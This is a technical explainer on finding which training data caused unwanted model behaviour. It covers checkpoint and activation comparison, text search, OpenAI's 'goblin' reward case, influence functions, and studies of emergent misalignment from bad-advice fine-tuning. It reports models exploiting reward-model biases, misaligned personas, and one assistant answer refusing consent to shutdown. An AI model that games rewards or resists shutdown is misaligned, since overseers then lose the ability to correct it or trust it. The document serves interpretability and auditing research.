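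Later stages can also strengthen a link that an earlier one created. Anthropic tested a model that exploits known biases in a reward model. It used the same 100 prompts for each bias at every checkpoint and found that DPO made the exploitation more frequent. Murray and colleagues tracked three of Tülu 3's habits from SFT through DPO to the final model. Each habit grew at some points and shrank at others, in ways they could not predict. None disappeared, so they could look for the sources of the final model's habits in the SFT data.

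A link that appears at one training stage can be partly caused by an earlier one. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model that differ only in the last stretch of pretraining data, which was ordinary web text for one and safety-related text for the other. After identical SFT, the two were about equally likely to refuse harmful requests. Identical DPO training then lowered the refusal rate on one set of such requests by 11.7 points in the web version and by 8.4 points in the safety version. Comparing checkpoints of either version would correctly trace the drop to DPO, but the size of the drop also depended on the pretraining data.

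One way to separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits from earlier stages is to train models with different sequences of stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses five: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or a form of reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. Few investigators of a finished model have the resources for this much extra training. They usually have checkpoints from only one sequence, which can narrow the search to one stage's data but can't rule out the other stages.

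### Comparing checkpoints from inside

Comparing answers works only if the investigator knows what to look for. Comparing activations can reveal changes that nobody has named yet. The investigator runs two checkpoints on the same prompts and calculates how much each SAE feature has changed on average. If aᵢ(x_t) is the strength of feature i at token t of text x, its mean over the text is

Zᵢ(x) = (1/|x|) Σ_t aᵢ(x_t)

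where |x| is the number of tokens. The activation shift Δᵢ is the average of Zᵢ over all the prompts in the second model minus the same average in the first. Wang and colleagues found their persona features by ranking shifts of this kind.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice mixes two changes, since the model has learned to give bad advice and has also read thousands of medical conversations. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, remove the second change with an aligned control. They fine-tune one copy of the model on bad medical advice and another on good medical advice, and define the shift as

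Δᵢ = Zᵢ(misaligned) − Zᵢ(aligned)

with both terms averaged over 44 test prompts. A feature that rises merely because the data is medical rises in both copies and cancels out. They did the same for legal advice and computer security, in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. The copies trained on bad answers gave misaligned responses to ordinary questions 17% to 35% of the time, and the controls at most 0.4%.

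In each model, most of the 200 features that rose the most were unrelated to misalignment and responded to things like the layout of a conversation, so a large shift does not show that a feature causes misalignment. The team read descriptions of the features and chose about 30 per model that seemed relevant, such as those for jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation. They then steered the aligned models with each one. About a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

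Pushing hard enough along any direction might damage a model, so the test needs a comparison with random features. Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features each, and measured the highest misalignment that each feature could cause without making the answers incoherent:

| Model | Average for chosen features | Average for random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
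| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The random features came from the same 200 with the largest shifts, so the size of the shift was almost useless on its own, and the benefit came from reading the descriptions. Even among the chosen features, larger shifts did not mean stronger effects. A ranking by shift alone gives an investigator a list of candidates, most of them probably irrelevant.

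Researchers should also try steering in reverse, by subtracting the feature from the misaligned model. Some features that caused the most misalignment in aligned models did little to repair misaligned ones, perhaps because fine-tuning had caused the misalignment through other features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its directions before training any misaligned model, because a direction extracted from an already misaligned model may only describe the result of training. According to the paper, random controls are also needed, because under superposition any direction overlaps with many features.

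Activations and answers can change at different times. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracks an OLMo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but a probe for the same information showed no clear decline. The model apparently still represented the information but had become worse at using it. When a complaint is about a model's answers, comparing activations can suggest what changed, but investigators need the matched prompts to establish when the behaviour began.

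### Searching the text

Once the investigator has a likely stage, the easiest next step is to search its data for the words involved. Murray and colleagues noticed that Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. They searched the SFT data for "iPhone 13" and found several examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of the phone.

For a more common word, it helps to count where it occurs. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset. For longer queries, the usual tool is BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives more weight to rare words. Most search programs discard very common words first, which can be a mistake here. Sindlinger and colleagues kept them because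 some of their sentence pairs differ only in a word like "not".

Pretraining data is too large to scan for every query, so search tools build an index in advance. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexes all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, so the program can find them without reading the rest. From each starting point in a model's answer, the program looks up the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the data. It keeps the passages made of the least common words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

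Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. Many matches aren't very relevant, and GPT-4o rated the top document 1.82 on average on a scale from 0 to 3. Exact matching also fails when the model changes a few words. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but often failed to rank the true source first for snippets longer than 15, after the researchers renamed the variables. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) tolerates replaced, added and missing words, so a search for "gold medal" can also find "bronze medals". It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, but its index takes up more than 20 terabytes.

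Some patterns involve no particular words. A search for "elucidate", for example, finds only some of the prompts written in formal language. Embeddings help find such patterns because they are vectors that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Murray and colleagues found that embeddings of whole prompts mixed up topic and style, so they had a language model write ten short descriptions of every prompt and ten of every response in Tülu 3's data, and embedded those. Given a bad answer, their tool picks the description that best captures the fault, finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions, and counts the kinds of prompt that those responses answered. For the unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts in formal, elaborate language.

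Text search is often enough when the training examples openly display the unwanted behaviour and share a distinctive word or style. The team can then remove or rewrite those examples and train again. If that works, the team has little reason to use a more elaborate method. Search is not enough for Betley's insecure code, where no example contains the hostility that the trained model shows, or for lists of numbers that pass on a love of owls.

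BM25 can still compete well with methods that need more compute. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which it was better than gradient-based methods at finding the documents that state a fact. That test suits text search, though, because a document that states a fact usually contains the same names as the question. It doesn't measure which documents taught the model the fact.

### OpenAI's goblins

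OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation in a deployed product. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. While OpenAI was checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI does not give the starting rates.

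The creatures appeared much more often with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI compared conversations under different settings. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including Nerdy, whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The rate per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it, or (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5).

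The prompts were not matched, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask about different things, perhaps including fantasy games. That seems unlikely to explain a 78-fold difference, but the comparison still can't separate the effect of the system prompt's instructions from the effect of how training had shaped the model's response to them.

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because the tasks are the same, this is much closer to a matched comparison. But answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general. Training would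 have made goblins more common in either case.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI measured the rate of creature words during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Comparing only the absolute increases could have hidden this pattern. If the rate had risen from 2% to 8% with the prompt and from 0.1% to 0.4% without it, both would have quadrupled, but the gap would have grown by 5.7 percentage points, making the problem look specific to Nerdy. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. The parallel rise fits that explanation, but another change during the same training run could also have raised both rates.

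The habit could also reinforce itself, because OpenAI reuses some answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" turned out to be similar tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering out every animal name would have removed useful examples.

A text search alone would have found the SFT examples but missed the original cause. According to OpenAI, that cause was a reward, which had taught a model the habit before the model wrote those examples. Deleting the examples might have helped, but as long as the reward remained, each new round of training could have added more goblins to the data.

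OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses from the comparison. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added to Codex not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction suppresses the mentions but doesn't remove the association the model learned in training.

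OpenAI's evidence is observational. The company compared responses, rewards and rates that it already had, and it does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward or without the SFT examples. The findings are consistent with each other and make the reward a very plausible cause, but they don't show how much of the habit came directly from the reward and how much came from the recycled answers. Future models won't separate the two effects either if OpenAI applies both fixes at once.

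A more direct test would change only the suspect part of the reward. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models on scores from a judge model with a hidden preference, and the trained models picked up the preference. The researchers then separated the part of the scores that different judges shared from the part that differed between judges. The differing part made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward, but when they removed it, the preference no longer passed on in either of the two settings they tested. OpenAI could do something similar by training two copies of a model on the Nerdy reward, one of them without the bonus for creature words, and comparing how often each mentions goblins when the Nerdy prompt is absent.

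## Ranking training examples with influence functions

When text search fails, as it does for Betley's insecure code, we could apply the counterfactual definition of a source by retraining the model without each example in turn and measuring how much the behaviour weakens. That would take 6,000 training runs, one per example, and several times as many to average out random variation between runs. An influence function estimates the results of those runs from one trained model. Influence functions are the best-known form of training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour.

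### The formula

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the total loss J(θ) = Σ L(zᵢ, θ) over all examples zᵢ. At a minimum, the gradient ∇J is zero, because otherwise another step could lower the loss. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves by some amount Δθ, and the new gradient has to be zero there:

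∇J(θ* + Δθ) + ε∇L(z) = 0

For a small move, ∇J(θ* + Δθ) is approximately HΔθ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Solving for Δθ gives

Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

An investigator wants to know about a query f, such as the log-probability of a hostile answer, and not about the parameters themselves. Multiplying by the gradient of the query turns the change in parameters into a change in f:

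Δf ≈ −ε ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing the example means setting ε = −1, so the predicted effect of removal is ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The example's gradient, ∇L(z), is the push the example exerts on each parameter during training. The query's gradient, ∇f, measures how sensitive the behaviour is to each parameter. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the push into the resulting change in the parameters. A push changes a combination of parameters very little if the other examples hold that combination firmly in place. H⁻¹ also accounts for parameters that compensate for each other, where a push on one moves the others too.

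Influence functions come from robust statistics in the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

### A worked example

A model with two parameters is small enough to check by hand. It predicts a person's rating from whether they have a skill and whether they belong to a certain group, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Group membership should not affect the rating. The training data contain nine people. Four have only the skill and are rated 1, four have only the group membership and are rated 0, and one has both and is rated 2.

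Fitting by least squares gives a skill weight of 1.167 and a group weight of 0.167. The model has therefore learned an unwanted link between group and rating, and the query is the group weight. Its gradient is (0, 1), since it depends only on the second parameter. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian and its inverse are

H = [[5, 1], [1, 5]] and H⁻¹ = (1/24) [[5, −1], [−1, 5]]

The model predicts 1.333 for the person with both attributes, which is 0.667 too low, so that example's gradient is −0.667 × (1, 1). Multiplying the three factors gives −0.667 × (−1 + 5)/24 = −0.111. The same calculation for the other examples, and an actual refit without each one, gives:

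| Inputs (skill, group) | Rating | Model's prediction | Predicted change in group weight if one is removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), one copy | 2 | 1.333 | −0.111 | −0.167 |
| (1, 0), four copies | 1 | 1.167 | −0.007 | −0.009 |
| (0, 1), four copies | 0 | 0.167 | +0.035 | +0.044 |

The formula ranks the examples correctly. The odd example is the source of the link, since without it the group weight is exactly zero. But the predicted change is only two thirds of the actual change, because H still includes the removed example. Without that example's contribution to H, the parameters move further. In least squares, we can correct for this exactly by dividing the prediction by 1 − h, where h = xᵀH⁻¹x measures how much an example's label affects the model's prediction for that example. For the odd example, h is 1/3, so the corrected prediction is −0.111 / (2/3) = −0.167.

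The middle row shows what the inverse Hessian contributes. A person with only the skill doesn't directly affect the group weight, so multiplying the two gradients without H⁻¹ would give zero. But these four people lower the skill weight. Removing one of them raises it to 1.211, so the skill weight accounts for more of the odd person's high rating and the group weight accounts for less.

### Gender associations in newspaper articles

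Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) were the first to use this method on an unwanted association in language, before chat models existed. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, they studied word vectors trained on 20 years of New York Times articles. Their query was a standard bias score that measures how much closer science words lie to male words than to female words, compared with arts words. The score was 1.14 before they removed any articles.

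These vectors come from GloVe, an algorithm that fits them to counts of how often words occur near each other. The team treated everything except the main word vectors as fixed, which splits the Hessian into one small block per word. A computer can invert these blocks exactly, so the team could estimate the effect of every article in the collection. To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and trained new vectors. Predicted and actual changes agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985), and removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the bias. As in the worked example, the formula underestimated the largest changes but ranked the sets correctly.

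On a collection of simple Wikipedia articles, removing the ten documents ranked highest by word counts lowered the bias score by 4%, while removing the influence formula's top ten lowered it by 40%. Some of the most influential newspaper articles contained only words related to the science and arts words in the bias score, and none of those words themselves.

Most of the top articles made sense to a reader. Obituaries of male scientists increased the bias, and a report on the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced it. But many of the top articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can easily move the vector of a rare word, so part of the 0.07% result comes from including rare words in the query. Someone who wants to remove the association itself, and not just lower one score, should check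 that the ranking stays similar when they change the words in the query.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a language model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert. Earlier work avoided storing it with an iterative procedure, but that can take thousands of steps per query, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

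Language models also violate the assumptions of the derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well, in which case H has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI. The matrix G approximates the Hessian but never has negative curvature, and the damping term λI adds a little curvature in every direction. With this replacement, the formula instead estimates how the model would change if it learned the example a bit better while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues expect this estimate to miss cases in which an example would lead the model to reorganise its representations.

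They approximated G with EK-FAC, which combines several simplifications:

1. It treats every layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. This leaves one block of the matrix per layer.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients at its output. EK-FAC treats these as statistically independent, so two small matrices can describe the block, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they have two million entries between them, compared with 10¹² for the full block.
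3. It computes the principal directions of the two small matrices, and combines them into directions for the whole layer.
4. It measures how much gradients actually vary along each combined direction, which corrects part of the error from the independence assumption. Dividing by these variances plus λ then does the work of the inverse.

Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation, but the investigator has to do it only once per model. For each query, the investigator computes ∇fᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹ once and multiplies it by the gradient of each training example.

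Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and used only the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that this omission lowered the accuracy of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523 in a very small language model.

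Even if the inverse is easy to compute, calculating a gradient for every document in a pretraining set takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues sometimes kept only the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses documents that influence the model without sharing the query's words. At other times they searched an unfiltered sample for many queries at once, so that they computed each training gradient only once. With both methods, they computed influence for only a fraction of the data and probably missed documents with more influence than those they found.

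### Comparing gradients directly

It is also possible to do without the Hessian. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step instead of a finished minimum. A step on example z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z). To a first approximation, the loss on a test example z′ then falls by

η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)

If the loss gradients for a training example z and a test example z′ point in similar directions, a training step on z also tends to lower the loss on z′. TracIn adds up the dot product of these gradients over all the steps that used z. Hardly anyone saves the parameters after every step, so the practical version adds up the dot products at a few saved checkpoints.

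TracIn scores training examples by their effect during training, whereas an influence function estimates how the model would change without them. The two can differ when the data contain near-copies, because removing one copy changes little even if the model learned a lot from the copies together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate, so the choice of checkpoints matters. In Garima and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the full scores better than the last checkpoint did, because by the end the loss had flattened and the gradients were small. In a model trained to recognise objects in photographs, an early checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one for mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned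 these categories at different times.

Many later studies nevertheless use only the last checkpoint, and often divide each gradient by its length, which makes the score a cosine similarity. Dividing by length prevents a few examples with huge gradients from topping every ranking, but it also discards how large each gradient was. In the worked example, the odd person's gradient is almost six times as long as anyone else's, and the cosine similarity doesn't reflect this.

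### Compressing gradients

A gradient has one number for each model parameter, so storing a gradient for every training example is impractical. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to shorten it to a few thousand numbers. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients and also shrinks the Hessian.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea. It first replaces the model with a linear approximation around its final parameters, so the problem resembles ordinary regression with gradients as inputs. It then projects the gradients at random and applies a formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a regression. The usual version of the formula has ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian, where Φ is the table of all projected gradients. The original regression formula also has a denominator, the same kind of correction that turned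 −0.111 into −0.167 in the worked example. Park and colleagues found that dropping it made little difference in practice, presumably because a single example affects its own prediction much less in a large dataset. TRAK averages the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of chance.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error from each step. The linear approximation and the projection can both cause large errors, so the exact order of the examples is unreliable. However, examples with much more influence than others still get much higher scores. TRAK is therefore reliable for finding a group of strong candidates, but not for ranking similar candidates within it. The main proofs assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples, whereas a language model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples has more.

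Projection can also take too much memory, because the random matrix is enormous. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected dimensions, it would take up 128 terabytes. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra, which, like EK-FAC, uses the fact that a layer's gradient is a product of input activations and output gradients. LoGra shrinks each of these before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient, and its projection matrices take up only about one gigabyte. It saves the small gradients in a database and answers a new query by searching for similar vectors. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LoGra processed examples up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC.

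TrackStar adds several corrections that turned out to matter for pretraining data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compute for each text z the vector

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

and score a training text by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's. V contains the typical squared size of the gradient for each parameter, so dividing by √V stops a few unusually active parameters from dominating. P is a random projection to 65,536 dimensions. R records how the projected gradients vary together, and since the factor R^(−1/2) appears in both vectors, their product contains R⁻¹, which takes the role of the inverse Hessian.

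The team estimated R from both the training texts and the queries, which suppresses whatever the queries have in common. Their queries all followed templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and when they estimated R from training texts alone, the top results mostly resembled the template. An investigator whose test prompts share a format would face the same problem.

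Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search all 160 billion tokens of pretraining data for an 8-billion-parameter model. They also found that earlier tests had been too easy. On a scale from 0 to 1, TRAK scored 0.401 when it had to find the sentence stating a fact among about 300 candidates, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million.

### How accurate are the scores?

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodelling score, a test for any method of this kind. Researchers train many new models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the scores the method gave its examples to predict how strongly the new model will show the behaviour. The test result is the rank correlation between these predictions and how strongly the models actually show it.

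Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, ran this test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They trained 400 new models and averaged the results over 50 queries:

| Method | Approach | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and treats each as uniform | 0.387 |
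| EK-FAC | Uses the final model only | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final model and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC's result means that the effects of changing the data are highly predictable in this setting, and that most of the other methods' error comes from their approximations. But to use MAGIC, investigators have to run the training themselves and save its intermediate states. For a model that someone else pretrained, such as Llama or Qwen, they can only use it to trace fine-tuning that they rerun.

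A correlation of 0.257 is low, but random subsets are a demanding test because each contains a similar mix of strong and weak examples, so the differences between them are small. An investigator usually removes only the top-ranked examples, and TRAK's theory, at least, suggests that the scores are most reliable for those.

How the methods rank can also change with the model and the measure. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with a text that the model wrote. They train one copy of the model to make that text more likely and another to make it less likely, then look for the training texts whose loss differs most between the copies. They assume that influence is roughly mutual, so that the training texts most affected by the output are also those that shaped it.

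Berdoz and colleagues tested their method on a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. They trained the model for one more step on the ten highest-ranked texts and measured how much the probability of the output changed. It changed by 77.7% with their method, 57.0% with the word-matching formula BM25 and 8.9% with TrackStar, compared with 8.8% for ten random texts. Chang and colleagues had found TrackStar better than BM25 on a similar measure, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's correction for features that the queries share and counted decreases in probability as well as increases. Their own score doesn't distinguish increases from decreases either, so it could rank a text highly because the text made the behaviour less likely, which is a serious drawback for someone choosing what to delete.

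### Choosing the query

The formula requires a quantity f with a gradient. A count of hostile answers is unsuitable because it changes in whole-number steps, but there are several substitutes.

The simplest quantity to trace is the log-probability of one response to one prompt. Grosse and colleagues did this for an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a science fiction passage in which the crew suspect that the computer Hal is lonely, and another described a man close to death in a desert. These look like plausible origins for the sentiment. But the answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, and the influence calculation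 used a model that had only been pretrained, so it could not detect any contribution from fine-tuning.

A single response also has a topic, a length and a style, and its gradient reflects all of them. Averaging the gradients of many responses weakens what is specific to any one of them. Quirke and colleagues used such a combined query for questions about biosecurity. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly related to the subject, and scored each token with MAGIC. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was left out.

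Averaging keeps whatever all the responses share. If every response gives advice in English, training examples that teach the model to do so will score highly. A contrastive query solves this by taking the difference between the log-probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, like those that Sindlinger and colleagues compared.

Judged responses extend the same idea to behaviour that nobody can reduce to a word. The investigator samples several answers yₖ to a prompt x, and a judge model gives each a score sₖ, with high scores for good answers. If s̄ is the average score for that prompt, the query is

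f = Σₖ (s̄ − sₖ) log p(yₖ | x)

Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 7 and 8. Subtracting each score from the average, 4.5, gives weights of 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −3.5. The query rises when the bad answers become more likely or the good ones less likely. Because the weights add up to zero, raising the likelihood of all four answers equally doesn't change the query.

This works only if the sample contains both kinds of answer. If 1% of answers mention goblins, a sample of ten will include no goblin answers about 90% of the time, and the differences between the ten scores will be mostly noise. For a rare habit, the investigator can sample many more answers, or use a fixed text or the strength of an internal feature as the query.

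### Which bad advice causes misalignment?

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to emergent misalignment. They used three of Wang and colleagues' bad-advice datasets, on cars, careers and education, and trained on 5,900 of the 6,000 examples in each. In most of the experiments, they fine-tuned the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B.

For the query, they sampled the misaligned model's answers to 44 questions, ten per question, and weighted them by a judge's scores, as described above. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, and separately by the cosine similarity of gradients at the last checkpoint. They then removed part of the data, retrained the model and counted its misaligned answers. They retrained it 12 times for each condition, once for every combination of four random initialisations and three orderings of the data.

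After training on all the career advice, about 45% of answers were misaligned. Removing 20% of the examples changed this rate by an amount that depended heavily on which ones they removed:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Some examples contribute more to the misalignment than others, and the scores identify which ones. The results on the other two datasets were similar. EK-FAC separated the examples only slightly better than gradient similarity did, while an example's length and the model's loss on it had little or no predictive value. Still, removing the most influential examples is a weak way to repair the model. Removing more than a thousand of them prevented only about a ninth of the misalignment, because the model learns much the same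 thing from the remaining examples, and even those with the lowest scores do some harm.

The researchers also trained models only on selected examples. With a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, misalignment was slightly higher than with the full dataset. Misalignment reached 60% with one selection of 5% and only 20% with another. A single pass over 1% of the data had little effect. But when the team repeated the examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the full dataset's misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

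Those experiments compare only the two ends of the ranking, so they don't show whether the scores are meaningful in between. To test this, the researchers sorted the data into ten equal groups by score and trained on each group separately. Misalignment generally rose with the score, though not at every step. It was about 20 percentage points higher with the top group than with a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower with the bottom group.

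Models trained on the least influential 20% also gave bad advice less often within the original subject, just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. The scores therefore partly measure how well an example teaches bad advice, rather than how strongly it connects bad advice with other misbehaviour. An investigator could try to separate the two by subtracting a query for bad career advice from the query for general misalignment.

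#### Comparison with a harmfulness classifier

Computing gradients is worthwhile only if it works better than ranking examples with a harmfulness classifier. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice as unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its confidence. Removing the 20% ranked most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the 20% ranked least harmful raised it only to about 47%. WildGuard was better at choosing small training sets than at choosing examples to remove. Training on its top examples produced more misalignment than training on its bottom ones, as with influence scores, though the difference was mostly smaller.

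The classifier might have had trouble only because all the examples were bad, so the team repeated the experiment with an even mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing EK-FAC's top 20% still reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%, even though WildGuard's contained more bad advice. For a dataset like this one, the small advantage may not justify the extra work. Influence scores are more useful when there is no obvious fault for a classifier to detect, or when every example has the same fault.

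#### Transfer between models

If the same examples were influential in every model, an investigator could compute the scores on a small model and use them for a large one. The researchers tested ten other Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and ranked the examples for each model using that model's own scores. In every model, removing the most influential 20% of examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential 20%.

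Scores from a different model worked less well. On the car advice, the rankings from most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other two datasets some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Other models' rankings still helped to filter OLMo's data, but they usually produced a smaller gap than OLMo's own. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families, so a smaller model from the same family is not guaranteed to be a good substitute.

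#### What makes an example influential?

Paulo and colleagues could not find a satisfactory explanation for why some training examples were more influential than others. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and selecting training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

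The most influential examples also seem more absurd than the least influential ones. One of the most influential tells a mobile developer who wants to move into research to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. Another suggests explaining a gap in a CV by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Among the least influential is a reply that recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but could be an honest mistake. If the persona explanation is right, absurd advice might more readily bring out a character who misleads people on purpose. But the ratings for wrongness and subtlety should have captured much of that difference, and they predicted the effects of training less well than the gradients did.

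## Ranking training examples with probes and sparse features

Ranking training examples using only their activations takes less compute than influence functions, which need a gradient over the model's parameters for every example. The investigator builds a direction v for the unwanted behaviour, runs each training example through the model, and averages the activations over the response tokens to get a vector a. The example's score is either the projection v · a, with v scaled to length 1, or the cosine similarity between v and a. Minegishi and colleagues used this kind of ranking to filter out the code closest to toxic features.

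A high score shows only that the model represents the behaviour strongly in an example, so the investigator still has to retrain the model to find out whether the top-ranked examples affect the behaviour.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues published a recipe for turning a description of a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy, into a direction that they call a persona vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, summarise the steps:

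1. Write prompts that elicit the trait and opposite prompts that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that are incoherent or don't do what the prompt asked.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two kinds, and subtract the second average from the first.

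Other language models can write the prompts and judge the answers, so the recipe needs little human work. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits.

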